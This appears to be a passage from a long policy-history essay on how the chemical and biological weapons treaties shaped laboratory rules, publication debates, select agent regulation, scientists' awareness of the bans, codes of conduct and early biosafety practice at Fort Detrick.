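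Withholding a paper is also less useful if readers could not repeat the work from the paper alone. Marris and colleagues point out that people learn laboratory skills largely through practice and by working beside others who have them, and that weapons programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq struggled with this. They found no mention of "tacit knowledge", the usual term for such skills, in the main policy reports on misuse of the new biology. Other writers reply that synthetic biology aims to make these skills less necessary. If they are right, a published method will become more dangerous over time. Today, a skilled government team would gain most from such a paper, but the rules made after 2001 were aimed mainly at terrorists.

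### From terrorists to accidents

By 2014, according to Engel-Glatter and Ienca, concern had shifted again, from the deliberate misuse of results towards the accidental release of altered viruses. One of their interviewees thought accidents were a much greater danger. That summer, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, may have been exposed to live anthrax because colleagues had not properly killed the samples. In October the White House paused federal funding for some experiments that could make influenza and the viruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. Scientists could still publish what they had already found.

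The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of risky proposals before funding. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that covered both dual-use research and work that might create a pandemic virus. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Donald Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days. He also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready, and to stop funding it in countries such as China. The term refers to experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The White House science office missed the deadline for the new policy.

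The BWC had been in force for almost 40 years when the funding pause began, and its text had not changed to require one. China and European countries were parties to the same ban, but their laboratories worked under different rules. Terrorism and accidents explain the timing of the pause much better than the ban does, although the ban had some indirect influence. It gave governments a reason to pass export laws like the one the Dutch used, and the discovery that the Soviet Union had broken the ban made them more afraid that weapons expertise would reach terrorists.

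Trump's order also asked for a public list of the dangerous research that institutions report, including projects the government has stopped. In the 1950s, the government paid for dangerous research at Detrick and kept much of it secret. The new policy would make it easier for the public to learn about such research, but would give scientists less money to do it.

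## What do the rules ask of an ordinary laboratory, and what have they cost?

Governments have seldom tried to stop chemists and biologists from publishing, but they have gone much further in controlling who may hold, ship and work with dangerous materials. These rules reach people who would never connect their work with weapons, such as the technicians who test mussels before sale. In chemistry, the main rules come from the CWC itself. In the United States, the BWC led to one short criminal law on germs, and the registration forms and background checks came later, in response to terrorism.

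### From treaty to laboratory bench

The United States took fourteen years to write its BWC promises into domestic law. Atlas (2009), in *Responsible Conduct by Life Scientists in an Age of Terrorism*, quotes the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, under which anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. The Act exempts peaceful and protective work. It put the general purpose criterion into American criminal law but did not require scientists to do anything in advance, so a bacteriologist who kept anthrax in a freezer for vaccine research in 1990 did not have to tell the government.

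Members needed more than a criminal law to carry out the CWC, because OPCW inspectors rely on governments to tell them which plants to visit. Congress passed the American implementing law in October 1998, eighteen months after the United States joined, according to the rule reprinted in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. By mid-1999 the US government still had not declared its chemical industry to the OPCW, and other members were trying to limit inspections of their own companies while their American competitors were not being inspected.

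Governments also regulate laboratories through export controls. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement that exporting countries set up in 1985, agrees on lists of chemicals, germs, toxins and equipment for which its members require export licences. A laboratory may therefore need a licence to send a culture to a colleague abroad, even if both countries belong to both conventions. The group had 43 members when Novossiolova and colleagues described it. It is older than the CWC, so its controls did not originate with that treaty, but the BWC's ban on helping others to acquire weapons gave members a reason to control germs.

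### What the chemical lists allow

The CWC's strictest controls apply to Schedule 1, which contains nerve agents, mustard agents and a few other chemicals with little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that factories make in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics.

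A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for all permitted purposes combined. With its government's approval, a laboratory may make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, but the government has to declare the laboratory to the OPCW, which may inspect it. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year is exempt from OPCW declaration and inspection. Most academic chemists need far less than that, so the treaty hardly affects them as long as they make the chemical themselves.

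National rules can be stricter than the treaty. American civilians may not make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes, according to *Restrictions on activities involving Schedule 1 chemicals*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, so a university chemist may make a mustard compound to study cancer but not to test a gas mask. Anyone importing a Schedule 1 chemical into the United States must buy it from another CWC country, justify the quantity and notify the bureau 45 days ahead, although the treaty requires only 30 days' notice. A Canadian laboratory that plans to make more than 100 grams of these chemicals a year must apply for a licence at least 200 days beforehand, according to regulations published by Justice Canada.

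Governments have also removed some burdens that make little sense. The UK government's *CWC Schedule 1 licencing regime exemptions* (2025) lets hospitals without a Schedule 1 licence hold approved medicines made from the nitrogen mustard HN2, in quantities that suit their patients.

### Saxitoxin and the shellfish laboratories

Some marine algae make a poison called saxitoxin. It builds up in shellfish that feed on the algae, and people who eat the shellfish can stop breathing. By 1998 more than 30 countries were testing shellfish for saxitoxin and related toxins. The only internationally accepted test used mice, and laboratories needed a little pure saxitoxin to calibrate it. They got this from the US Food and Drug Administration or Canada's National Research Council, free or at cost. One supplier sent it in units of 360 micrograms, far below a fatal dose.

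The US Army had studied the same toxin as a weapon at Detrick, and in 1984 the United States proposed adding it to the draft CWC. The OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014) records that some negotiators thought it belonged on Schedule 2. The negotiators settled on Schedule 1 in 1992, in the last stage of the talks. As a result, the sending and receiving governments both had to notify the OPCW 30 days before any shipment, however small, and the receiving country could not pass the toxin on to a third.

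In September 1998, scientists at the OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* reported that delivery of the standard, which had previously taken days, could now take six or eight weeks. Nobody can predict when the algae will bloom, so a laboratory could run out of the standard during an outbreak. Supplies of a radioactive form, which researchers needed for some newer tests and for work on antidotes, had stopped except in countries that could purify the toxin themselves, and some research had halted completely. The supplies probably stopped because of the ban on passing the toxin on, since one country might purify it and another add the radioactive label.

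Thirteen scientists signed a statement that the notice period "puts at risk human lives" and proposed a solution based on transfers of less than 5 milligrams, which they said would cover urgent research and health needs. One signatory, Joanne Jellett, had a commercial interest because she ran a company that sold test kits, but most of the others worked on public monitoring or research. The seminar's report describes late deliveries and stopped projects, but no deaths caused by delays.

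Governments had known about the problem for months. In the spring of 1998, the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, could not agree on a solution. At the next session, Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela asked for an interim arrangement to protect their people's health. The *CBW Conventions Bulletin*, a quarterly that Meselson helped to edit, reported that they had strong support but the Council again failed to reach consensus. The OPCW's lawyers then advised that the Council could not change the rule, even through the treaty's simplified procedure for technical changes, because the rule was not purely technical.

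The Council adopted a temporary guideline that October. It then used the simplified procedure after all, and no government objected. The change took effect on 31 October 1999, two and a half years after the convention itself. Countries still had to amend their own laws, and Finland was the first to report doing so, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000).

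The amendment lets governments give notice at the time of shipment for 5 milligrams or less of the toxin, if the purpose is medical or diagnostic. The scientists had also asked for relief for urgent research but did not get it. American importers now give three days' notice for a shellfish test, but a physiologist who orders the same vial to study nerves must still wait 45 days. The amounts posed no military threat and the amendment was only one paragraph long, yet test laboratories waited eighteen months for temporary relief. Industrial chemists had spent years explaining their needs to the negotiators in Geneva, but shellfish inspectors were a much smaller group, and most of their evidence reached the OPCW after the rule was in force.

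Export rules have since become stricter for some of the same scientists. *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (Federal Register, 2023) added four kinds of marine toxin to the American control list and removed cholera toxin. One of these, the gonyautoxins, comes from the same algae as saxitoxin.

### How plague samples became a federal matter

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris of Ohio ordered plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier. He had trained in microbiology and was linked to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. He used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The collection shipped three vials and became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delay. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law forbade him to buy the bacteria, and the 1989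 Act applied only to people who wanted a weapon, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

Morse (2015) describes this history in *Pathogen Security*. He worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and helped lead the committee that designed the government's response. In 1996 Congress told officials to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The CDC drew its first list of 42 "select agents" from the Australia Group's list, and from April 1997 laboratories that sent or received them had to register. The American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 members to comment on the draft, and the CDC accepted many of their suggestions.

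Laboratories that already had the agents and never shipped them did not have to register, and this mattered in 2001. When the FBI asked for a list of everyone with the anthrax strain used in the letters, the CDC could not give a complete one. Congress responded with two laws:

- The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess an agent in a type or quantity that a peaceful purpose does not justify, with up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the holder wanted a weapon. The Act also barred some people from select agents altogether, including users of illegal drugs, people with a dishonourable discharge and most citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism.
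- The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 required laboratories to register the possession and use of select agents, as well as transfers. Everyone with access has to submit fingerprints for a government background check, and federal officials may inspect the laboratory.

Laboratories also have to keep inventories of their samples. At the end of 2012 the programme covered more than 400 facilities and about 13,000 approved people. After investigators traced the anthrax letters to an army laboratory, the government added stricter rules for 13 agents. Laboratories that hold these agents need three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. They also have to continuously assess whether their staff are suitable and train staff to report suspicious colleagues.

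Only the 1989 Act was passed to carry out the BWC. The possession offence of 2001 copies the treaty's test of peaceful purpose almost word for word, but Congress wrote it because of the anthrax letters. The list, the registration and the background checks were responses to the Harris case and the attacks of 2001. The treaty did not require this approach. Germany, also a party, had its own anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no new biosecurity law in response. It relied on safety laws going back to 1900, when it began to license scientists who worked with dangerous germs.

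### What happened to anthrax and Ebola research

In May 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the best-known study of the rules' burden on research, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, excluding reviews and other work that the rules did not affect. They also tracked how many scientists entered the field and which institutions wrote papers together. To estimate costs, they calculated the number of papers per dollar of federal research funding. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

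| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose sharply because funding grew even faster than costs. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reported the fall in anthrax papers per dollar and, in its headline, attributed it to the laws. A university announcement from CMU Portugal, *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*, put the increase in cost at two to five times and described a "systemic loss of efficiency".

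The *Klebsiella* figures suggest that part of the rise had nothing to do with the rules. Adjusting for them leaves an increase of nearly four times for anthrax and about one and a half times for Ebola. Even this probably overstates the effect of the laws. Morse points out that the study did not allow for the kind of research the money bought, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and high-containment work. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. *Klebsiella* research does not usually need the most expensive laboratories, so it is an imperfect comparison.

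The larger difficulty is that the anthrax letters led to the new rules and the new biodefence money at almost the same time. Grants pay for equipment and training before papers appear, and a field whose budget suddenly grows many times over will probably produce less per dollar, even without new paperwork. A comparison with countries that increased funding without adopting such rules would be more convincing. Morse helped to write the original rules and had some reason to defend them, but his objections are sound. More recent work has mostly dealt with other questions. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, from 2022, is about how officials should choose agents for the list.

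### Who left, and who stayed

Several prominent scientists publicly said they would give up select agents rather than comply, but the study found no general exodus. New scientists entered anthrax and Ebola research after the laws passed, with no similar influx into *Klebsiella* research. Many of these newcomers did not stay, and some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

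The work also spread to more institutions instead of concentrating in a few large centres, and military laboratories collaborated more with others. American anthrax researchers wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues, but Ebola researchers did not. In interviews, most scientists said that collaboration had grown, though transfers of organisms, especially to other countries, had become slower and more tedious. The new funding may have hidden some of the damage by attracting new laboratories while the rules drove out old ones.

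The costs were probably a heavier burden for small laboratories, because a fence or an alarm costs about the same however many people work there. In surveys in 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had paid for security improvements out of research funds, and more than 20 per cent said the rules affected their collaborations.

The rules may also have led to the loss of old microbe collections. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that curators had destroyed many of them rather than register. The government tried to find new homes for unwanted collections. Nobody knows how many disappeared, or how many would have closed anyway for lack of money.

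### Did the rules stop anyone?

Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or releases of select agents and no reports of theft. Most described possible releases, which are a safety matter. The CDC confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed that package.

This is reassuring about shipping but weak evidence that the rules prevented theft. There are no comparable figures from before the rules, and a careful thief could take a small sample from a living culture without a noticeable loss. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the one person known to have killed with an American laboratory's anthrax had legitimate access to it. Many of the listed microbes also live in the wild, where a trained person could find them. The rules do more to restrict access to smallpox, which no longer circulates.

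The clearest benefit is the one the rules were first written to provide. Harris could not simply fax a false letterhead today, because the supplier would have to check that he was registered. After 2002, investigators could also find out which laboratories held a particular organism. One remaining gap, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal article, is that the rules cover the complete genetic material of listed viruses but not shorter pieces.

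Most scientists who work under the rules seem to accept them. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. People who had left the field because of the rules were presumably less likely to answer. Many respondents feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers, which gives researchers some reason not to report a miscounted vial.

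## Do working scientists know the treaties and feel bound by them?

Scientists who handle anthrax or plague in American laboratories know the government regulates their work, because it has taken their fingerprints. Most biologists and chemists never encounter such rules, so any influence the treaties have on them depends on what they know and believe.

People who say that the bans have become part of scientists' professional identity may mean that scientists reject chemical and biological weapons, or that they connect the bans with their own work. A virologist could be appalled by germ warfare and still never ask whether anyone might misuse her results. Researchers have studied how often biologists think about misuse, but have hardly ever asked them whether they reject the weapons, probably because the answer seems obvious.

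### Do they reject the weapons?

Most of the evidence that they do consists of what their organisations have declared. American chemists voted for the Geneva Protocol, and microbiologists cut their tie to Fort Detrick, before either convention existed. In 2005, 68 national academies of science agreed that scientists should refuse research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind", according to Rappert, Chevrier and Dando, in *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, a 2006 paper for the diplomats who review the BWC. (BTWC is a longer abbreviation for the same treaty.)

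Declarations like this are weak evidence. An academy does not consult every scientist in its country, and it gives up nothing by signing. The wording is also easy to accept. Many of the scientists who built American germ weapons thought they were protecting their country, so they could have signed the same promise in good conscience.

The arguments biologists make when challenged are more informative. In British seminars in 2004 and 2005, biologists defended some alarming experiments by saying the results would help with vaccines or warn governments of a danger. They took for granted that the weapons were wrong and that other people would make them. This fits the claim that scientists reject the weapons, although nobody would be likely to argue for germ warfare in front of their colleagues.

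### What do they know about the treaty?

Malcolm Dando, an arms control specialist at the University of Bradford, and Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, organised those seminars. *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (Dando and Rappert, 2005) describes 25 sessions, all but one at British universities. About 25 people attended each on average. Dando and Rappert used departments' regular seminar series so that people with no interest in weapons would also come. They showed slides about disputed work, such as the Australian mousepox experiment, and asked whether the researchers should have done and published it. They recorded the discussions and analysed the transcripts.

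Participants almost never mentioned the BWC, and those who did rarely understood it. Usually no more than a tenth of an audience had heard of the mousepox experiment, which arms control specialists had been discussing for four years. Across the 24 British seminars, only 19 people brought up any outside information about weapons, arms control or current policy, and three of them got it wrong.

The organisers had not expected to hear so often that science is inevitable. Participants argued that if one laboratory held back, another would do the experiment, so there was no point in asking whether anyone should. One said that stopping such work was "almost like trying to stop the sun rising tomorrow morning". Others said that British universities were not the places to worry about, or that controls would burden honest researchers without affecting terrorists.

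Dando and Rappert never asked directly whether people knew the treaty. They inferred ignorance mainly from people not mentioning it, but a biologist who is asked whether a journal should have printed a paper has no particular reason to bring up a 1972 agreement. Many people in the larger audiences did not speak at all. The organisers also chose the slides and supplied most of the facts, which they acknowledged gave them a lot of influence over the discussion. Self-selection by individuals is a smaller problem here than in an email survey, because staff were expected to attend the seminar series whatever the subject. But departments did select themselves, since the organisers approached 85 and not all took part.

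The pair then took the seminar abroad, with these results by late 2006:

- In the United States they held 12 seminars. Participants knew more about the policy debate than British ones did, but nearly all the host organisations were receiving biodefence money.
- In South Africa 249 people came to seven seminars. Two audiences overwhelmingly welcomed proposals to oversee research and three overwhelmingly opposed them. In the three hostile seminars some participants treated fear of bioterrorism as an American preoccupation and the organisers as its agents.
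- In the Netherlands the national academy helped to find hosts, yet the organisers arranged only four of the eight or more seminars they had planned. They suspected that departments thought the subject irrelevant.
- In Finland they held two seminars, at universities that the foreign ministry had chosen for their work on human pathogens.

Rappert and colleagues concluded that life scientists in all these countries were generally unaware of what the BWC prohibits. The programme later grew to about ninety seminars, according to IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute. Dando, summarising surveys in Europe and Asia, suggested that scientists are probably unaware because universities seldom teach the subject.

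In 2008 a team at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory surveyed people at the US Department of Energy's laboratories and found that 89 per cent considered themselves familiar with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) (Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues, 2008, *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences*). But only 47 people answered, out of 173 invited, and recipients could pass the link on to others. The team drew its list largely from people who had attended a training course on the BWC two years earlier, and 57 per cent of respondents had taken it. The result shows at most that people who have been taught about the treaty remember having heard of it. Even that is uncertain, because 63 per cent also claimed to know its provisions on "biosafety" and "biosecurity", although its text uses neither word. They may have been thinking of later meetings, where the parties discussed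 both.

There seems to be no comparable survey of chemists. A plant manager who has shown OPCW inspectors around will have heard of the CWC, but most university chemists work below its reporting threshold and may never meet an inspector. Students probably learn about the convention only if a lecturer happens to care about it.

### Do they think about misuse of their own work?

The largest survey of life scientists asked about bioterrorism rather than the treaty. Between August and October 2007, the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) emailed 10,000 AAAS members. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*, 1,570 of them (15.7 per cent) completed the questionnaire and another 384 answered part of it.

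Sixteen per cent of those doing research at the time thought their work had dual-use potential. Fifteen per cent of all who answered the question said they had changed how they worked because they feared that someone might use their research for bioterrorism. The most common change was saying less about their research in conversation. About 4 per cent had decided against an experiment or project, and about 4 per cent against working with particular people. A few respondents added remarks about keeping foreign students away from American laboratories, which the committee in charge found disturbing.

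The committee had expected far fewer changes. In an informal poll at a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 participants guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had made such changes. The survey had found 260. Even if nobody who ignored the invitation had changed anything, that would be 2.7 per cent of the people with working email addresses. The true share of these members is between 2.7 and 15 per cent, or higher if the people who ignored the email were more worried than those who answered it, which is hard to believe.

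Some evidence suggests that respondents were unusually close to the subject. A quarter said that they had worked with select agents, while the committee estimated that fewer than a tenth of the country's life scientists could legally be doing so. Part of the gap may exist because some respondents did the work before registration became compulsory, or used amounts of toxin too small to require it. The National Academies advised readers to treat the results as hypotheses. The organisers could not check who had declined to answer because they had separated members' names from their replies.

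Whether scientists think of misuse depends heavily on their field. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes three discussion sessions and a panel that the Swiss Academy of Sciences held with 46 scientists. Those who worked with dangerous pathogens, and some synthetic biologists, said they regularly discussed the risk of misuse in their laboratories. The others thought awareness was low among their colleagues, students, safety officers and managers. Graduate students said their courses had covered biosafety and scientific integrity but not misuse. Engel-Glatter and Ienca interviewed Swiss scientists after the bird flu dispute and found that all of them knew about the debate, but few had considered how it applied to their own research.

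These Swiss scientists had agreed to talk about misuse, so they were probably more interested in it than most scientists. That makes the finding of low awareness more convincing.

In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) asked scientists how often they considered a risk in their own work, and later how often a typical researcher in their field should consider it. In early 2022 they invited 347 people from life-science departments at one leading American university, admitted only those who said they manipulated DNA or RNA, and offered $20 for a proper answer. They received 183 replies (53 per cent) and kept 127 after removing people who had rushed or failed an attention check. Each person answered about only one kind of risk, so the group for each risk was small.

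| Result | Laboratory accidents | Deliberate misuse of materials | Release of harmful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt at least some unofficial responsibility for the risk | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Had received formal training on it | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Faculty who considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should | 3 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Other staff and students who did so | 4 of 19 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 22 |

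Nearly everyone accepted responsibility for misuse, but almost nobody thought about it as often as they believed scientists should. It is easy to accept responsibility on a questionnaire, so those answers deserve less weight than the admissions of neglect. Most participants worked with low-risk organisms and thought their laboratories could do little harm. Some of them may have been right to think about misuse rarely, and may have set too high a standard for other scientists.

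These studies are biased in their subject matter as well as their samples. Marris and colleagues point out that discussions of dual-use research usually describe a well-meaning researcher and a malevolent outsider who steals or copies the work. The treaties deal first with governments, which have built their weapons by employing scientists. A biologist who knows that terrorists might misuse a paper may not know that a defence ministry's request might also break the law.

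### Codes of conduct

Governments usually respond to low awareness by asking for teaching and codes of conduct. The BWC's parties were already discussing education at their review conference in 1986, according to the National Academies' *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011). In 1996 they wanted textbooks and courses in science, medicine and military training to cover the treaty. They devoted their 2005 meetings to codes of conduct for scientists. At those meetings, Germany suggested licensing people who work in genetic engineering or with dangerous microbes, on condition that they were trained in the treaty.

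Professional bodies have since written many codes. Oeschger and Jenal compared eight and found that they generally tell scientists to consider how others might misuse their work, reduce the risk, follow the law, protect sensitive materials and teach their students to do the same. The codes differ on how much scientists should give up to reduce risk. Germany's Max Planck Society tells its researchers that they may have to abandon a project whose risks are disproportionate, even if it is legal. The German Research Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, emphasises free communication of results.

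Three international documents are the most prominent:

- The Hague Ethical Guidelines (2015) are the work of experts from more than twenty countries, whom the OPCW brought together. Their central principle is that chemistry should benefit humankind and protect the environment. Chemists should guard materials against theft and diversion, know the relevant laws and report misuse to the authorities, and those who supervise others should make sure that their staff do no harm with chemicals. According to Novossiolova and colleagues, the guidelines are meant to supply elements for codes that other bodies write.
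- The Global Chemists' Code of Ethics (2016) came from a workshop in Kuala Lumpur that the American Chemical Society organised for chemists from several regions. The drafters used the Hague guidelines as a starting point. Their code is broader and covers the environment, research conduct, publishing, safety and security, so weapons are a small part of it.
- The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines (2021) are for biologists. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, developed them with scientists from many countries, after China had proposed a model code to the BWC's parties. They contain ten principles, one of which asks scientists to respect the laws and norms against biological weapons. Others deal with matters such as training, risk management and the responsibilities of institutions.

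None of these texts binds anyone unless an employer, a society or a government adopts it. The OPCW still promotes the Hague guidelines to universities, chemical societies and industry, and invites organisations to endorse them, but an endorsement does not show whether any chemist has read them. The BWC's parties have discussed the Tianjin guidelines but have not made them mandatory. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of the three texts has changed what scientists know or do.

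The evidence on older codes is discouraging. In the 2007 survey, 82 per cent of respondents wanted professional societies to have a code on dual-use research, but 66 per cent did not know whether they already belonged to a society with one. Another 16 per cent said they belonged to such a society, but many of them were wrong. Respondents most often named the American Society for Microbiology (101 mentions), whose code obliges members to discourage the use of microbes as weapons but does not discuss dual-use research. The AAAS came next, with 85 mentions, although it had decided in the late 1980s not to have a general code for its members.

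Journals can more easily enforce a rule, since an editor can refuse a paper. Staff at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed 400 life-science journals, and *One Study, Two Paths* reports that only 7.7 per cent of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had reviewed such manuscripts without ever having heard the term "dual use". The American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals did screen papers, but by 2008 their reviewers had dealt with more than 16,000 manuscripts and the journals had modified only four because of dual-use concerns. Two more went unpublished because their authors would not supply full methods.

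The Swiss academy began its discussions intending to write a code, but most participants doubted that one would be useful. They disliked the restrictive tone of existing codes and wondered how anyone would enforce a new one. Some preferred a single sentence like the doctors' Hippocratic Oath. The academy instead published an information brochure with real examples of research that raised these questions. That was probably a sensible choice, since the scientists had said they wanted discussion and teaching. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, later adopted a dual-use code for its own employees.

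### Drug designers who had not thought of it

The Spiez Laboratory also prompted the best-known recent admission by scientists that they had overlooked how their work could be misused. The laboratory runs a conference on how new science might affect the weapons conventions, and invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines, to speak about misuse. To prepare, the company's scientists tested whether their software could propose toxic molecules as well as safe ones, and were alarmed to find that it could.

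Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company described the experience in a 2022 article, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, written with Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of the Spiez Laboratory. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote. Urbina and Ekins had been vaguely aware of concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but assumed these did not apply to them because they worked on computers. Even the company's projects on Ebola and nerve toxins had not led them to connect those concerns with their own work.

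These scientists clearly rejected chemical weapons and were shaken to find that their tool could help design them. Yet they had not connected the ban with their work, and the laboratory rules gave them no reason to, because those rules cover dangerous materials, which a computer model does not need. If the company had stocked a listed nerve agent, an official would have explained the law to its staff.

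The case also shows that the treaties can reach people indirectly. The Spiez Laboratory works for the OPCW as well as the Swiss government, and without its invitation the company might never have considered misuse. This is only one company, and an unusual one, because it accepted the invitation and then published something embarrassing about itself. Other companies may have already thought about misuse and kept quiet, or may still not have thought about it. The article suggested a code of conduct for companies in the field, modelled on the Hague guidelines, and better ethical training for science students. A code would have done little for these scientists while they believed the subject did not concern them.

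### Two readings of low awareness

Low awareness may be a sign that the ban has succeeded. People can feel bound by a law they haven't read, as most do by the law on murder. Both conventions permit or prohibit work according to its purpose, so a biologist who studies a virus to treat patients complies with the BWC even if she has never heard of it. In the 1950s, a microbiologist might have had a former classmate at the US biological weapons laboratory at Detrick, or considered a job there. Microbiologists today have no weapons laboratory they can openly join, so they don't have to decide what they think about one.

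This view has some merit, since most scientists do low-risk work. Real alarms also seem to be rare. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that reviewers have flagged very few experiments since 2003, despite the billions of dollars the United States had spent on biodefence, and that people keep citing the same short list. Few alarms could mean that there is little danger, or that reviewers had no agreed way to weigh possible harms against benefits, a gap the article identifies in the proposals of the time.

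The other reading is that the treaties never reached the profession. Universities did not teach them, even after the parties had asked for this at one conference after another. Awareness is highest among people who receive biodefence money, handle dangerous pathogens or have attended a course. If scientists had simply absorbed the norm, awareness would probably depend less on funding and training. The 2022 survey of a single university fits this reading, since scientists there had far more training on accidents than on misuse and thought about accidents more often.

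The comparison with murder also fails in borderline cases. Anyone can recognise a murder, but even specialists disagreed about whether some of the American army's defensive projects in the 1980s broke the BWC. A scientist who has never heard of the treaty would refuse an open request to build a germ weapon, but she might accept a contract to alter a pathogen "for defence" without asking who would check the work or whether she could publish it. She also would not know that her country has promised to prevent such weapons as well as forbid them, and so has reason to want her help if a colleague's work looks suspicious.

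The two readings are compatible, because scientists can reject the weapons without recognising a connection between the weapons and their own work. The studies support the view that most biologists are unfamiliar with the treaties, though much of the evidence dates from 2004 to 2008, and the people who collected it generally wanted more education and concluded that it was needed. Scientists very likely do reject the weapons, but the evidence for this is mostly resolutions and polite statements. A better study would give scientists a few borderline projects and ask which ones the conventions allow and what they would do if a colleague proposed one. It would also compare people who had taken a course on the conventions with people who had not. Researchers would have to assign the course at random, because in the surveys so far the scientists who know most about the treaty often already had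 a reason to learn about it.

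## Did the bans make laboratories safer?

Biologists learn far more about preventing laboratory accidents than about misuse. Much of what they learn comes from Detrick, where the army's safety staff worked out the methods while their colleagues were developing germ weapons. Civilian laboratories were already adopting these methods in the mid-1960s, so neither President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 nor the BWC can have started the process, although the renunciation may have helped. The chemical weapons treaty is stricter and has inspectors, but there is little sign that it made chemists' laboratories safer.

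### Skill and accepted risk

In the 1930s microbiologists relied mostly on their own technique for protection. The habits that kept stray germs out of a culture also protected the scientist from infection. Laboratory directors made whatever rules there were. Karl Meyer, who ran the George Hooper Foundation in San Francisco, let junior staff work with psittacosis, a lung disease that people catch from birds, only if they had already had it. When junior staff caught brucellosis, he blamed "carelessness or poor technic".

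This attitude outlasted the war. A 1950 account of safety at the NIH praised "skilled hands, alert minds" and said that scientists sooner or later gave up protective gadgets. Bernard Davis, who caught tuberculosis while studying it in a civilian laboratory, remembered "a rather 'macho' attitude" to infection there. In November 1953 Arnold Wedum, the director of safety at Detrick, spoke of "a well justified pride in our martyrs to public health research" but thought it was time for a change, according to Invention & Technology's *Why There Hasn't Been An Anthrax Outbreak*.

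Wedum's staff had used harmless bacteria in place of dangerous ones to show that ordinary steps, such as emptying a pipette or running a blender, could put invisible droplets into the air. Even a skilled worker could therefore catch a disease without making any mistake, and telling people to be careful would not prevent it.

### Safety in a weapons laboratory

Detrick had a Safety Division from August 1943, and a year later it employed 86 people. Its main wartime job was to contain the germs and keep the work secret. The army's official history of the programme warned that an outbreak in the nearby town of Frederick "would be disastrous because of the resultant publicity". Staff showered and changed clothes on leaving the laboratories, and furnaces sterilised the exhaust air. Staff could not donate blood, because an enemy might learn from unusual antibodies what the Americans were studying.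 In September 1944 three researchers found anthrax culture overflowing from a tank towards a storm drain and stopped it with an earth dam.

Scientists still managed their own safety inside the laboratories. Sixty people caught infections during the war, including 25 who had skin anthrax, and none died.

Wedum, a physician and bacteriologist, arrived in 1946 and focused the division on the individual worker. His best-known tool was the safety cabinet, a steel and glass enclosure around the laboratory bench. In the simpler type, a fan draws air in past the worker's arms and out through a filter or furnace, which keeps droplets from drifting back into the room. The most secure type is sealed, and the worker reaches in through attached rubber gloves. Detrick had 62 cabinets by 1953. Its safety staff later assigned each organism to the type of cabinet it needed, and today's biosafety levels follow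 the same logic.

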